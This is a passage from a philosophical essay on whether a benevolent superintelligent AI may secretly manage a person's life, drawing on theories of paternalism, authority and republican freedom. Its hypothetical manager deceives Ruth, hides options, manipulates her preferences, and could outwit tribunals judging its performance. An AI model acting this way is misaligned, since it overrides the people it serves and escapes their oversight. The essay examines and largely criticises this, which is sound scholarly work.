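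| 3 | May not | May intervene | May intervene |
| 12 | May not | May not | May intervene |
| A limit that no gain can buy out | May not | May not | May not |

If overriding Ruth counts as even a small loss, that would rule out most of what the manager does for her in a day. If ten more minutes' sleep is worth 1 unit to her and overriding her counts as a loss of 3, the manager should ask her before it resets the alarm.

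### What overriding someone costs

The philosopher Sarah Conly sees little harm in overriding people's choices for their own good. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people are so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that governments should sometimes force them to do better, for instance by banning cigarettes. She requires the benefits to outweigh the harms, and she counts as benefits what people themselves want in the long run. Her argument therefore supports a manager that stops Ruth from smoking if Ruth wants a long life. It gives less support to hiding the advertisement, because Ruth may want to play as well as she can and be willing to accept some lonely winters to do so.

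Joel Feinberg argues in *Harm to Self* (1986) that no benefit can justify overriding a person's authority over her own life, which he compares to a country's sovereignty over its territory. A neighbouring state has no right to annex even a tiny island that it would govern better. Feinberg does allow people to intervene to check that a choice is voluntary. In an example that goes back to Mill, a stranger may hold back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, but only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the stranger must let go. Ruth's manager would never need to hold anyone back to find out what they know. Feinberg's view would allow it only to tell Ruth about the second winter.

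Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both think that a paternalist wrongs people by putting his own judgement in place of theirs. Shiffrin calls this an intrusion into a person's range of agency and an insult to it. Quong thinks the paternalist's low opinion of the other person's abilities denies her the status of an equal. Michael Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) builds on their work and adds that some intrusions are much worse than others.

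Cholbi distinguishes three powers that people use when they make a choice: recognition, which is seeing that something is worth considering; discrimination, which is weighing the options and settling on one; and satisfaction, which is carrying out that choice. In his example, a recovered alcoholic doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could keep him ignorant of the attractions of alcohol by eating with him only in dry restaurants, changing the channel when beer advertisements come on and steering him away from friends who drink. She could let him consider drinking but exaggerate its dangers. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide from him that a hard-drinking friend has phoned to invite him out.

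All three cases involve deception, and the mother wants the same result each time. Cholbi thinks hiding the phone call is the least objectionable, because the son has set the goal himself and she only doubts whether he will stick to it. Exaggerating the dangers is worse, because she is trying to set the goal for him. Keeping him ignorant is worst, because she controls which goals he can think about. She also trusts him less in each successive case.

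To illustrate with numbers that are not Cholbi's, overriding someone might require a gain of more than 2 units when it affects only satisfaction, 5 when it affects discrimination and 9 when it affects recognition. A guaranteed gain of 6 would then justify hiding the phone call or exaggerating the dangers, but not the campaign to keep the son ignorant. Ruth wants to be alert in the mornings, so a manager that picks the best minute to wake her interferes only with satisfaction. If it hides the advertisement, it interferes with recognition, because she never gets to consider the post. Hiding the advertisement is paternalistic even though the manager only withholds information, since Cholbi counts withholding information as paternalism when someone does it to regulate another person's choices for her own good.

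Cholbi therefore treats paternalism as a strong but never decisive objection to an act, so a large enough gain could justify even the mother's campaign.

### If the manager's judgement really is better

Someone who trusts Ruth's judgement less than his own usually insults her because he has no right to be so confident, but the manager does have that right. It also doesn't rank Ruth below any other human, since it is better than all of them at predicting how their lives will go. Few people feel insulted that a calculator multiplies faster than they do, and Ruth could accept that the manager understands loneliness better than she does without thinking less of herself. If paternalism were wrong only because it is insulting, there would be little wrong with the manager's paternalism in the dome.

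But Cholbi thinks the insult comes from the intrusion, and a person can intrude without misjudging anybody. Suppose Ruth writes a speech for the beekeeper's birthday, and a guest who writes far better swaps her pages for his own just before she stands up. He is right that his speech is better, and Ruth may agree as she reads it aloud, but she can still object that it was her speech to give.

Cholbi considers the reply that a person loses little when someone else takes over powers that she uses badly. He answers that respecting a power that can go wrong means respecting it even when it does, because otherwise we would be respecting only good results. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Ian Carter, who thinks that we should treat adults with a certain minimum of ability as if we couldn't see how well they reason. We may notice that one friend is wiser than another, but we shouldn't let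 that influence which decisions each is allowed to make. Cholbi compares this to a judge who has to set aside hearsay or a forced confession. The manager can't help knowing exactly how well Ruth reasons, but it can refuse to act on that knowledge, just as a judge can refuse to act on a forced confession she has read.

Courts exclude forced confessions partly because such confessions are often false and because using them would encourage the police to extract more. Neither reason applies to a manager that makes no mistakes and coerces no witnesses, which weakens the comparison with the judge. Cholbi's deeper answer is that we should treat a person's will as authoritative "for no other reason than that it is her will". But this repeats the claim disputed by anyone who thinks overriding people is not bad in itself.

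Suppose that when Ruth was 22, a man she had met in Lisbon wrote to ask her to join him there, and her mother burned the letter. Ruth finds out at 46. She also learns, beyond any doubt, that she would have gone, that the marriage would have been wretched, and that her mother had known this for certain. Ruth may be relieved that she avoided the marriage and still be angry about the letter. Her anger isn't about a risk to her happiness, since her mother took none, and it can't be about a worse life, since she had a better one.

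Someone who thinks that only well-being matters can explain the anger as a learned response. In ordinary life, people who claim to know what is good for others are often mistaken or self-serving, so we learn to resent them all, even in a made-up case where the meddler was right. Like Silverstein's account of our attachment to reality, this explains the attitude without showing that it is wrong. Many people would still think that the mother owed Ruth an apology, and if she did, there is some moral reason not to override someone even when doing so benefits them.

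The case doesn't show how much greater. If the man in Lisbon would have killed her, Ruth would probably forgive her mother at once, which counts against Feinberg's limit. Medical practice supports the limit, since in many countries an adult who understands her condition may refuse a blood transfusion even when her doctors are sure she will die without it. But doctors who respect her refusal may also doubt that they know what is best for her, because her religion might matter more to her than survival. The manager has no such doubt, so the rule about transfusions is only indirect evidence about what the manager may do.

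### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that knowing better doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones to make. But his reply to such a person is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

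To get from knowing best to having the right to rule, we need a principle that connects them. Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a post from Estlund's debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, considers the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. This is the permission premise applied to a country. If it were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. Estlund thinks that can't be right, and that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument.

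In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund explains that his question has answers in some cases, but he doesn't think "because I know best" is one of them. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if accurate, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". In the dome, the manager does know best by stipulation. But this comparison doesn't help the manager much, because a majority has no obvious right to decide where Ruth works either. If all her neighbours voted that she should stay in town, she could ignore them.

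Estlund compares elections to jury trials. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because the trial is a reasonable way of finding the truth and people with very different views can accept it. Someone who knows for certain that an acquitted man is guilty still may not lock him in her cellar, because her knowledge doesn't give her the authority to punish him.

He therefore proposes that a claim to expertise can justify power only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. It need not be acceptable to the crazy or the vicious. Part of the manager's claim might pass this test. If it had published its forecasts for twenty years and every one had come true, it would be unreasonable to doubt what it says about the second winter. But plenty of sane and decent people deny that happiness is all that matters, so its claim to know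 what Ruth should do with her life would fail if it depended on the welfare premise.

Joseph Raz's principle would suit the manager better. It holds, roughly, that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act on your own reasons more successfully by following her directives than by relying on your own judgement. *Political Authority and Expertise* reports the philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't separate expertise clearly enough from authority. It adds that political questions are often so complex that nobody has enough expertise to settle them. *Authority and Expertise* points out that an expert's directives don't help people who find those directives as hard to identify as the reasons behind them, and that different citizens may have reason to follow different experts. A superintelligence avoids these practical difficulties because it is the best expert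 for everyone and can put its advice in words a child could follow.

But Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which is probably true of a bread recipe but not of choosing a husband. Raz is also describing an authority that gives directives, and Ruth's manager gives none. She may have excellent reasons to do whatever it tells her, so it could tell her what to do, but those reasons don't entitle it to arrange her life without her knowledge.

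People do accept some bosses who know better. Doctors know more than their patients, but Estlund thinks a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Parents don't need a child's consent to pull her out of the road or send her to school. Their authority depends on her not yet being able to run her own life, and good parents gradually hand it over as she learns. A guardian for an adult who has lost the ability to decide comes closest to the manager. But *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) explains that many legal systems expect a guardian to make the decision the person herself would have made, given her goals and values. If Ruth were in a coma on the closing date, a guardian who knew how much she wanted the post might have to send off her application, even if he expected her to be lonely there.

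Whether a person may be managed like a child depends on whether she can form aims of her own and pursue them well enough. Ruth has done so for decades, and the arrival of a much cleverer being doesn't make her any less able. A defender of the dome could answer that we are all children next to a superintelligence, and we would certainly look like children to it. But parents don't get their authority from being much more intelligent than their children. If they did, a brilliant adult could take charge of a dull one, and a child prodigy might have a claim to govern her parents.

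### Asking Ruth

Most of these objections would disappear if Ruth had agreed. Cholbi explains that when a person gives at least minimally rational consent, nobody is replacing her judgement with their own, because her judgement authorises what happens. She may even consent without knowing the details. People who say they would love a surprise party leave the date and the guests to their friends, and Ruth could ask the manager to arrange some happy coincidences without telling her about them. The manager would then be holding the tram at her request.

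General permission has limits. Permission to arrange someone's party doesn't include permission to break off their engagement, even if the engagement is a mistake. If Ruth had asked only for happy coincidences, the manager would go well beyond what she agreed to by hiding a job she would have wanted.

The manager would also have to be careful about how it asked for consent. Cholbi discusses an argument by George Tsai that people can be paternalistic even when they offer only good reasons. They may pile up arguments while pressing for a quick answer, or choose a moment when the other person can't think clearly. The manager knows which day, which tone of voice and which true story about a contented neighbour would get Ruth to agree. To leave the decision to her, it would have to let her pick the time, consult people it hadn't coached, and take as long as she liked.

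Even if the superintelligence already knows what Ruth would say, it still has reason to ask her. An official who knew exactly how she was going to vote still couldn't fill in her ballot. We do sometimes act on consent that a person would have given, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because nearly anyone would want them to. But surgeons do this when the patient can't answer, and Ruth is able to answer for herself.

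David Enoch argued in 2017 that hypothetical consent matters more than this suggests, because "autonomy" covers two values. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over one's life. The other is non-alienation, which a person has when her life fits her deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't replace sovereignty, but it can be relevant to whether what happens to someone is alien to her. If Ruth would gladly have agreed to the new bread recipe, she has no reason to feel alienated by it, even though the manager made the decision for her.

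That seems right about the bread, and a person might reasonably care little about having the final say over recipes. But the manager hid the advertisement because it knew that Ruth would apply, so it can't appeal to what she actually wanted. It would have to appeal to what she would want if she knew about the second winter. Even if she would then want to stay, the manager could tell her about the winter and leave the choice with her.

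### Binding a future self

Ruth might want to give up some of her choices in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make "Ulysses contracts", in which they agree while well to treatment they expect to refuse when ill. Cholbi notes that forcing that treatment on them isn't paternalistic, because they consented to it.

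London and Heidari give the example of someone who knows that he sends regrettable emails when drunk, and who can install software that makes him solve simple but detailed maths problems before he can write. People worried about scams could similarly set up an AI system that cuts off suspicious calls or stops them from buying gift cards after receiving a suspicious message. London and Heidari approve of such systems because the users start them, aim them at particular behaviour they can foresee, and limit the restriction's duration and scope.

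A contract for lifelong management would be much broader than that. Mill argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and a man who sells himself gives up all his future freedom in a single act. This argument fits awkwardly with Mill's opposition to paternalism, since a man who understands the contract and wants to sign it might reasonably object to being stopped. Feinberg was readier to let people dispose of their own lives, but he thought a state could still refuse to enforce slavery contracts because it would be so hard to verify that they were voluntary. The manager can always tell whether a choice is voluntary, so Feinberg's practical reason wouldn't apply.

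A better reason for refusing is that Ruth's contract would last long enough for her values to change. The sailors restrain Ulysses only for the length of a song, and he has the same aims before and after it. If Ruth signs at 46 and wants to leave at 60, she may have come to value other things for good reasons, and her judgment isn't impaired as his was. Holding her to the contract would let the younger Ruth overrule the older one on a matter that now concerns only the older one. The manager can respect both by directing her life until she asks it to stop. If she expects to waver, it could make her wait a month before her request takes effect.

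### People born in the dome

Children born in the dome never sign anything. Their parents might agree on their behalf, but only until the children are old enough to decide for themselves. After that, a defender might say that people accept the manager by enjoying what it gives them. John Locke said something similar about governments. Estlund replies that people can enjoy the benefits of a state without realising that they are consenting to anything, whereas the point of requiring consent is to let them decide whether to be under the authority. His reply is even stronger against a secret manager, because Ruth can't have accepted its rule by eating bread made from a recipe she thinks is her own.

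If everyone knew about the manager and stayed, their staying might come closer to consent, provided they had somewhere else to go. David Hume made this point against Locke in 1748 with the example of a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by remaining on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown. Staying in the dome would count as agreement only if there were a decent life outside it and people knew enough about that life to compare the two.

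Estlund doesn't think that all authority needs consent, since hardly anyone has consented to the state. He points out that consent given at gunpoint is void, and asks whether a refusal can be void too. In his example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help her carry the wounded. It would be wrong for him to refuse to follow her directions, so Estlund argues that he is under her authority whether he agrees or not.

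This could support a manager that organised rescues or stopped people from harming one another, because refusing to cooperate would wrong someone else. It gives less support to managing Ruth for her own happiness, because her refusal may be foolish but would not wrong anyone else.

### Paternalism in the design of AI

London and Heidari wrote about AI systems that help people with things like shopping, reading and care in old age, and they set out conditions for justified paternalism that can also be applied to the manager. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman, involves two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto the downtown train, and the other pulls her off. He may do so because four things are true:

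1. He knows what she would choose, given her own goals and values, if she were thinking clearly.
2. She is ignorant of a fact that would lead her to choose it.
3. There is no time to tell her.
4. Pulling her off burdens her less than the wrong train would. (He couldn't justify injuring her, or stopping the whole train.)

Paternalism is unjustified if the paternalist misjudges the person's values, overrides an informed and considered choice, could have told her what she needed to know, or imposes too great a burden. Complete information protects the manager from misjudging Ruth's values and underestimating burdens, but it makes it much harder to argue that there was no time to tell her. The friend on the platform had seconds to act, while the manager foresaw Ruth's mistake and had months to tell her about the second winter.

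London and Heidari also propose a more general test, which doesn't assume that everything a person values fits on a single scale. Suppose Ruth cares about how well she plays and about having company. Staying at home would give her 5 for playing and 9 for company, and the conservatory would give her 9 and 4. Neither life is better in both respects, so both are among her best options, and it is up to her to choose between them. Under the test, someone else may take away one of her best options only if she still has another at least as good in every respect she cares about. London and Heidari count information about job openings as a resource, so hiding the advertisement takes away the conservatory. Staying at home doesn't replace it, because she would get only 5 for playing. The manager would have passed the test if it had found her a different post worth 9 and 6.

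By this test, a manager that chose the life with the higher total would wrong Ruth even if its arithmetic was perfect. But the test treats her values as fixed, so we can't use it to judge a manager that first makes her care less about playing and then hides the advertisement.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, argues that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It acknowledges that this could turn into paternalism, and distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those goals for her or enforces them. The paper compares a good AI adviser to a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice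 to him. It also suggests measuring an assistant's success partly by whether the user learns to do the task without it, as one might judge a parent or a teacher. Ruth's manager would do badly by that measure, because it has taught her nothing about sleep, bread or making friends.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let a system resist a user's short-term preferences when these conflict with her stated long-term goals. They leave open when it may do this based on its own view of her flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Even stated goals are difficult to rely on, because people change their minds. Suppose that in January Ruth asks an assistant to help her save for a year at the conservatory, and in June she asks it to book an expensive holiday. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided that she would rather travel. The assistant can remind her of the plan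 and ask which it is. If she says she has changed her mind, it should book the holiday, unless she told it in January to hold her to the plan for a set period.

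## Domination by a power that is kind but cannot be resisted

Suppose Ruth's manager gives up every habit that critics of paternalism dislike. It leaves the conservatory's advertisement where she can see it, passes on her brother's real letters, and asks before it changes anything. But it could resume those habits tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. In the republican tradition of political thought, which began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, that power is enough to make her unfree.

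### The slave of a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a free person does not live under anyone else's will, even a benevolent one. Under his 1997 definition, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that are yours to make.

Interference includes more than force. Pettit counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misrepresenting it by lying or by manipulating how someone sees it. A manager interferes with Ruth if it hides the advertisement or forges her brother's letters. Holding the tram takes no option away from her, so it may not be interference.

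Power is "arbitrary" here if its holder can use it or not as he pleases, whether or not he uses it unfairly or capriciously. Pettit's test in 1997 was whether anything forces the holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes the word to mean "unchecked" and warns against confusing an arbitrary power to interfere with a power to interfere arbitrarily. A manager that made only excellent decisions would still have arbitrary power if nobody could check it. The sailors who tied Ulysses to the mast, by contrast, interfered with him without dominating him, because he had told them to.

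The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, which people need in order to live well in their society and which everyone can exercise at the same time. They include speaking one's mind, moving house and changing jobs. Ruth would have exercised two of these liberties by going to the conservatory. A manager that could change only her bread recipe would hardly dominate her, even if it never asked her permission.

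Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge whether people have enough protection. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns people's reasons more than their feelings, so a defiant slave still fails it, while a citizen who trembles only out of timidity passes. Power can also make people less free without their knowing about it. Pettit says that someone who learns only afterwards that she was in another's power will recognise that she wasn't fully free at the time. Ruth would learn this about herself if she found out about her manager.

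The main rival to this account is freedom as non-interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained by comparing options to open doors. A person is free to the extent that nobody has closed the doors in front of her, including doors she doesn't want to use, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like his cell. Pettit accepts this and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close a door at will. A Roman slave whose kind master lets him come and go as he likes for forty years is as free as his neighbours by Berlin's standard, but not by Pettit's, because he has needed his master's permission the whole time. The same is true of a wife whose husband has legal powers over her that he would never use. *Digital Domination* applies this reasoning to AI, so Ruth would still need permission if the doorkeeper were a machine.

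Critics such as Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson object that this makes domination inescapable. Ruth's neighbours could band together and overpower her, so they seem to dominate her too. Pettit replies that such a group might form, but no actual agent has that power over her until its members know they could act together. His claim about the neighbours is open to dispute, but the manager is a much clearer case of domination because it already exists and knows exactly what it can do.

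### Sparrow on being kept as pets

In 1970 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that once computers got control we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this have tried to work out how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness wouldn't remove what is wrong with the future Minsky described. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. The argument can be set out in four premises:

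1. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices whenever it wanted to.
2. We could not check it or overthrow it, so nothing would force it to respect our interests as we see them.
3. Anyone with that sort of power over people dominates them, however well he treats them.
4. People who live under domination are not free.

Conclusion: people living under a friendly superintelligence would not be free.

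Sparrow infers that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real possibility has a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it. He takes his second premise, that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to control it, from the people he is arguing with, who want to make AI friendly precisely because they expect this.

Defenders of a friendly AI might reply that it would interfere only when this was in our interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does the same is still a dictator. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if those who hold it justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens can stop them if the justification fails. He sees some merit in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of an AI that carries out our decisions rather than making its own. But citizens couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that stopped carrying out their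 decisions, the way they can ultimately overthrow a government.

Another reply is that designers could build the AI so that it never wanted to act against us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. He still thinks we would be at the machine's mercy if it could harm us should it want to, and that we would keep our freedom only if its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with such a limit would be an agent at all. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours. A stricter republican might deny that we would be free even with such a limit, because we would still have a master, though one incapable of cruelty.

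In the dome, the manager's goodwill is certain, which removes much of what makes dependence frightening. Sparrow expects people to flatter their machine and to find it hard to make plans, in case it stops treating them well. But Ruth's manager will always treat her well, and she can't flatter it because she has never heard of it. Pettit distinguishes the worry that someone will probably interfere with you from the worry that you are in their power at all, and only the second applies to Ruth.

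It is hard to say how much that worry matters by itself. Suppose Ruth rents her flat from a man who may evict her at a day's notice but who, she knows for certain, never will. A lease wouldn't let her stay any longer, but she might still want one so that she could stay by right rather than because he is good. That seems reasonable, though probably not worth giving up much happiness for. Most people would rather live beside a powerful manager that never touched their post than beside a nosy neighbour who had already burned one of their letters.

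Kolodny thinks slavery is degrading mainly because the slave ranks below another human being, and he applies this idea only to relations between individual human beings. If he is right, living under a machine might not be humiliating in the way that having a human master is, although he grants that being under an alien power can also be objectionable. Pettit thinks it more likely that slaves mind being vulnerable to the master, in which case it matters little whether the master is human.

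### Would a good God be unwelcome?

Some people don't mind the idea of being a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that we want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time. Luck explains that the disagreement matters because, if life under a friendly superintelligence is the best we can hope for and is still bad, we can decide against building one without estimating the risks. Similarly, if the best outcome of a flight were a hijacking that everyone survived, nobody would need to know the odds of a crash before refusing to board.

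Luck's objection to Sparrow is that his argument works equally well against God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nobody to have dominating power over us.
3. God, if he existed, would have that power.

Conclusion: we should not want God to exist.

Many people would be glad if there were a good God, including some who don't think there is one. They have to reject a premise of the argument about God, and that premise might also fail in the argument about AI. Luck uses a fairly thin conception of God, taken from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. God is therefore perfectly good, because a being that knows what is best and has no irrational impulses will do it. Such a God might never intervene in the world, but he must be able to.

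Luck then looks for a difference between God and the machine that would let believers keep Sparrow's argument. God's goodness can't be the difference if a friendly AI's goodwill doesn't prevent domination. People couldn't look God in the eye as equals, and although he might consult them before flooding the world, they couldn't remove him if they disliked the result. His good character might leave him unable to want certain things, but nobody concludes that he isn't an agent. Luck adds that you are an agent even though you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

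A superintelligence also differs from God in that people decide whether it exists, and its builders would be choosing a master for everyone else. Someone could welcome a good God and still object to a company imposing a godlike ruler. Many believers also think that God mostly leaves people to make their own mistakes. Few of them would be pleased to learn that he hides job advertisements to keep them cheerful, so their attitude to God isn't much evidence that they would accept a manager like Ruth's.

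Luck himself rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least if this means completely free. Under the heading "Optimal freedom", he describes two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, grow decadent and fearful, and plan to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with having a dominator that interferes only when it is right to.

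Luck supports this with the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but should have some power to do so because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible but has to do enough good to justify the harm. He isn't suggesting that adults are like children next to a superintelligence. It would be right to step in if a parent burns a child with a cigarette, but wrong to do so because the parent scolds the child a little too harshly.

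Sparrow could accept much of this. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, provided we recognise what we would be losing. So Luck gives a good reason to think that freedom from domination can be outweighed, but does not show that losing it doesn't matter.

His examples also give little support to the pleasure dome. The AI that stops the attack protects the aliens, and whoever stops the parent protects the child, but Ruth's lonely winter would hurt only Ruth. Luck says in a note that we should want whatever degree of paternalism is warranted. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open how much is warranted, and a dominator that agreed with Mill would never have hidden the advertisement. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

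The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold think that the search for safety may itself lead to rulers of this sort. Human beings do terrible things to one another, and a powerful AI that adopted our ordinary standards would amplify our faults, so for safety we should want machines that are ethically better than we are. But such machines might keep us to their standards so skilfully that we never noticed the limits, and we would have exchanged our autonomy for life in a "well-curated moral zoo". Price and Vold see an early form of this exchange in medicine, where an AI that allocated resources more fairly than people do would also take some discretion away from senior doctors.

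They point out that losing a freedom can be progress, as when societies stopped people from keeping slaves, sending children to work in factories or smoking in restaurants. Each was a freedom to harm someone else. Where people are dangerous to each other, there is a real choice between safety and autonomy. A manager that prevented wars and left Ruth's career alone would give her most of the dome's safety while taking away much less of her autonomy.

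### Why kindness gives the manager a reason to interfere

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses that people might suffer if AI systems became very powerful. People could come under the illegitimate power of those systems (domination), they could lose the capacity to build flourishing lives for themselves (incapacitation), and humanity could lose its influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). Bales assumes that the AI systems don't care about human flourishing, so his conclusions need some adjusting for a benevolent manager.

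Incapacitation is the hardest to judge in Ruth's case. She has friends, work and good bread, so she has everything a flourishing life needs, but she has very little power to build a different life. Disenfranchisement would be complete, however happy everyone was. Bales says that humanity would be largely disenfranchised even if people kept control of the Earth while AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy, and under the dome people wouldn't control the Earth either.

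Bales points out that power over people doesn't always disempower them. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and to help them develop. Bales also mentions the view that power over someone is domination unless the holder exercises it for that person's benefit. By that standard Ruth's manager doesn't dominate her, because it does everything for her benefit. But the coach is a poor argument for the standard, because his players have agreed to his methods. A coach who took children off the street, and whom nobody could refuse, would seem much less honourable even if he trained them superbly.

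Bales points out that a kind manager has a reason to control us that an indifferent one might lack. A machine that didn't care about us would have a reason to control us only if it needed our labour or feared our resistance. If it were far more capable than we are, it might have neither reason, though it might still take the resources we live on. Ruth's manager is also far too capable to need or fear her, but it still has a reason to run her life, and to interfere with the advertisement, because its purpose is her happiness.

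### A right to leave and a right to object

Power that people can check isn't arbitrary, so a defender of the dome might keep the manager and give people some control over it. A right to leave would be the simplest form of control. Kolodny thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable if people can easily escape it, or if it covers only a small part of their lives. Suppose Ruth may move at any time to a valley where the manager does nothing.

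The manager knows on which evenings she thinks about leaving for the valley, and can arrange for the beekeeper to drop in on those evenings with a jar of honey. She might never leave, even though nobody had forced her to stay. Her right to leave would be worth having only if the manager left her alone while she thought about using it. Even if she left and the manager stopped watching her, she would still be in its power, because it could follow her into the valley whenever it liked.

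A right to object is closer to Pettit's own remedy. In 1997 he wrote that a decision need not be arbitrary if people can effectively contest it when it does not reflect their interests or ideas. The townspeople could, for example, set up a tribunal to hear complaints and overrule the manager.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines why checks like this work on existing institutions and whether they would work on a superintelligence with limited authority. The directors of a central bank may be secretive about their reasoning, but legislators can still question and replace them, so one weak check needn't weaken the others. Each check depends on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If they can't judge a superintelligence's performance, all the checks weaken together. The superintelligence could also foresee how they would measure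 its performance and influence the results.

The tribunal could try to judge the manager by its record rather than its reasoning. This works well for rain forecasts, but if Ruth stays at home because the manager told her about the second winter, nobody will ever see whether she would have been lonely. The manager would also know which witness would sway each member of the tribunal. Rost tests the superintelligence against six requirements for legitimate government and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, but Rost thinks domination by a permanently superior mind calls for new political theory.

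A right to object is also different from the power to prevail. If enough national parliaments in the European Union object to a proposed law, the European Commission must review it, but can still go ahead. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked support among the member governments. The parliaments got what they wanted because the Commission also faced more powerful opposition, and the tribunal has no such ally.

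The manager could always choose to obey. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, who received emergency powers from the Romans in 458 BC and resigned within sixteen days, as soon as the crisis was over. But a Roman dictator who stayed on too long risked opposition from other powerful Romans. If the manager steps down only because it is good, the townspeople still depend on its goodness. The same difficulty affects the "Shepherd Test" that *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes for advanced AI. A system that passed would understand the danger of domesticating human beings, for instance by manipulating their preferences, and would avoid it. It would make a far better manager, but we would still be relying on its scruples.

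### An adviser with no power to enforce

People could have a less powerful manager instead of trying to control a powerful one. An adviser could tell Ruth about the second winter and leave the decision to her, and she would still get much of the benefit of its knowledge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider a computer program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let that estimate determine the sentence. As Rost points out, this arrangement depends on judges who can still make up their own minds.

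Ruth would find that harder with a superintelligent adviser. It knows how she would react to every true thing it could tell her, so it could get her to do almost anything by choosing what to mention. Pettit counts such manipulation as interference. She could reduce this power by fixing the form of its advice beforehand. For example, it might have to answer only what she asked, follow rules that other people had written, and give the same answer to anyone in her position. It would still foresee her reaction, but it would be much less able to choose its answers to produce the reaction it wanted.

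The adviser must also be unable to do anything except advise. If it could stop trams and intercept letters but had decided not to, Ruth would be in the same position as a tenant of the landlord who never evicts anyone. An adviser without those abilities would dominate her much less, but it wouldn't satisfy the capacity premise, because it couldn't bring about whatever it knew to be best. To answer the domination objection, a defender of the dome must therefore either limit the manager's power and lose some of the happiness it could have produced, or keep its full power and argue that the happiness is worth living under that power.

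### Many communities

Nozick's utopia, described in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, would let people make that choice separately. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and doubts that any one kind of life would be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found, join and leave different kinds of communities, and nobody may impose one vision on everyone else. A community may have strict rules that Nozick would not accept from a state, because its members can leave. One town could be fully managed by an AI, another could have an AI adviser, and a third could have no AI.

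This is an attractive answer to disagreement about the dome, because people who want Ruth's life could choose it knowingly. But Nozick also has a central authority that settles disputes between communities and stops them from attacking one another, and he recognises that someone has to keep this authority to its task. If the manager were the authority, every town would be in its power, including the one with no AI. It could also predict which town each person would choose after reading a given description of the towns, and write the descriptions to steer that choice. If the manager belonged to just one town, the others would survive only because it left them alone.

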